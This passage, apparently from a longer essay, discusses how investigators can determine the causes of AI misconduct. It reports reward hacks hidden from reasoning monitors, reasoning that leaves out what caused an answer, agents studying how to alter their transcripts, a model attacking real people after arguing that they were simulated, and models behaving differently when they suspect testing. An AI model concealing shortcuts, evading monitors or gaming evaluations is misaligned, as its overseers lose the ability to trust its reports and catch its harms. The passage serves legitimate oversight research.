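Even with a complete record, investigators can mistake suspicious material for evidence of a cause, as they did in the USS Iowa case. The training text of a large model contains crime novels, hacking manuals and many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so a search for the source of almost any misconduct will find a plausible candidate. A suspicious document is evidence only if models trained on it misbehave more often than models trained without it.

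The obvious motive for a model's behavior may also be the wrong one. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to give people what they seem to want, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misalignment to it. On this account, a model that schemes in an experiment may be doing what the experimenters seem to want. This would call for a different remedy from scheming for its own ends, even if the harm were the same.

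### Hiding something

Lawyers treat concealment as evidence of consciousness of guilt because they assume that people hide acts they recognise as wrong. Google has published a case in which training made a model silent about its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

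If a scorer deducts marks when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
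- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though the model hacked more. In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that training can teach a model not to mention its hacks, but gives little idea of how often that happens.

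Simply failing to mention a shortcut therefore doesn't show that the model considered it wrong, since training could have removed the words without affecting anything else. Such an omission is more like a file lost to automatic deletion than one that somebody destroyed to keep it out of court.

One could object that the model had in effect learned what the graders disliked and hidden it from them, and that guilty concealment in people is often no more than this. A child may stop mentioning broken plates, for example, without having learned anything about handling plates. The objection has some force, but we can't tell from silence alone whether a model learned to hide something or merely lost the vocabulary for it.

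Deception that takes several steps can help distinguish intent from error, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face studied how to alter their own transcripts. A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer is also informative, because a model that writes the truth in one place and something misleading in another had the truth available. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely to produce such misleading outputs than the earlier Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the tendency. AISI cautions that it tested few scenarios and that the models may have recognized they were being tested.

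### The actor's own account

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, and concludes that written reasoning is often a rationalisation that leaves out the true cause.

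Newer results vary more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5%) than in their final answers (about 28.6%), and suggests that they suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and this comparison relied on keywords.

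An investigator can use these rates to judge what a model's silence about a hint means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint drove an answer, and that the model never mentions a hint that did not matter. If it mentions the hints that did matter 40% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 38%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, silence lowers it to about 9%. On the same assumption, an admission written before the answer makes it certain that the hint drove the answer. So an investigator can rely much more on what the reasoning contains than on what it omits, and needs to know the particular model's rate before drawing a conclusion from an omission.

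Tests that plant an answer may be unfair to written reasoning, because the model doesn't need to work the problem out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the causal role of the text depends on how difficult the task is. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must help produce the answer. But the range of problems that require written steps is shrinking. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. With that much unwritten reasoning, an agent could plan a fairly intricate act.

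AISI's researchers had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability too.

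Questioning a model afterwards raises a separate problem, because it may have no access to the causes of its behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers evidence for functional self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues think the evidence so far is insufficient.

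Courts listen to defendants explain their actions even though people can be wrong about their own reasons. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. If a model's account fails in the same way, that alone seems a weak reason for investigators to exclude it. But courts have other reasons to listen to defendants, such as fairness, and jurors have a lifetime's experience of when people deceive themselves. Nobody has that experience with models, although the gap may narrow. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a narrow setting in which researchers could tell accurate self-reports from inaccurate ones by the model's internal structure, because models that reported accurately used more similar computations for deciding and for reporting.

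AISI's follow-up to its July incident shows how an account can fail in practice. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the challenge in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

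If the model sincerely took its targets for simulations, the attack rested on a false belief, which would make it a mistake in Reason's sense. Its separate answers count against that reading but do not quite refute it, because a model may weigh the evidence differently when answering a plain question than in the middle of a task. The legal doctrine of wilful blindness may not fit, because it requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth, and a bad argument for a convenient conclusion is not clearly such a step. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

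### Running the event again

Investigators can rerun an AI agent in roughly the situation where it failed, whereas nobody could put the Popi M back in calm water to see whether the hole opened again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in a model, changes the prompt and samples 30 new responses for each version. In one case, Google's Gemma model had misdescribed a small function that returns random numbers between limits called "max" and "min". It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the system renamed the limits "a" and "b". A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

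The team also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internals and asked it to predict the results of such experiments. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the transcript alone, so for now replay is probably more useful than these tools when both are available. However, training a model on the results improved its predictions of whether a change would alter its own behaviour, including with kinds of prompt it had not trained on.

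The main limit is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes or suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared.

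Suppose an agent deletes data in 50% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of replays, 1,000 replays will contain about 10 deletions among the 960 suspicious runs and 20 among the other 40. The overall rate of 3% would understate the risk, because the agent would delete data in half of its real tasks if it didn't suspect a test. An investigator could count only the runs with no sign of suspicion, but Li and colleagues point out that how often models mention being tested is a lower bound on how often they recognise it.

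A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it concludes that nothing there has consequences, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggested. An investigator therefore cannot assume that the real rate of bad behavior is higher than the rate in replays.

Replaying the recorded log unchanged answers part of this worry, because the model receives exactly the text it received in the original event and has no more reason for suspicion than it had then. Awareness becomes a problem when investigators alter a condition, or when the agent takes a new action and someone has to invent a website's or person's reply. Replay should therefore be most reliable for the single decision at the recorded point, and less reliable for a long episode like the attack on the software project, in which the maintainer would have to be simulated.

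It is much less helpful for judging whether a repaired model is safe, since there is no original event to copy. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that is merely confused by a test's oddities and one that strategically exploits them can behave identically during the test, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

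Investigators with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. When OpenAI and Apollo Research did this, misbehaviour reliably increased, and Anthropic saw the same in some cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). The rate under suppression may be closer to the rate in real use, but part of the increase could come from other changes that suppression makes to the model.
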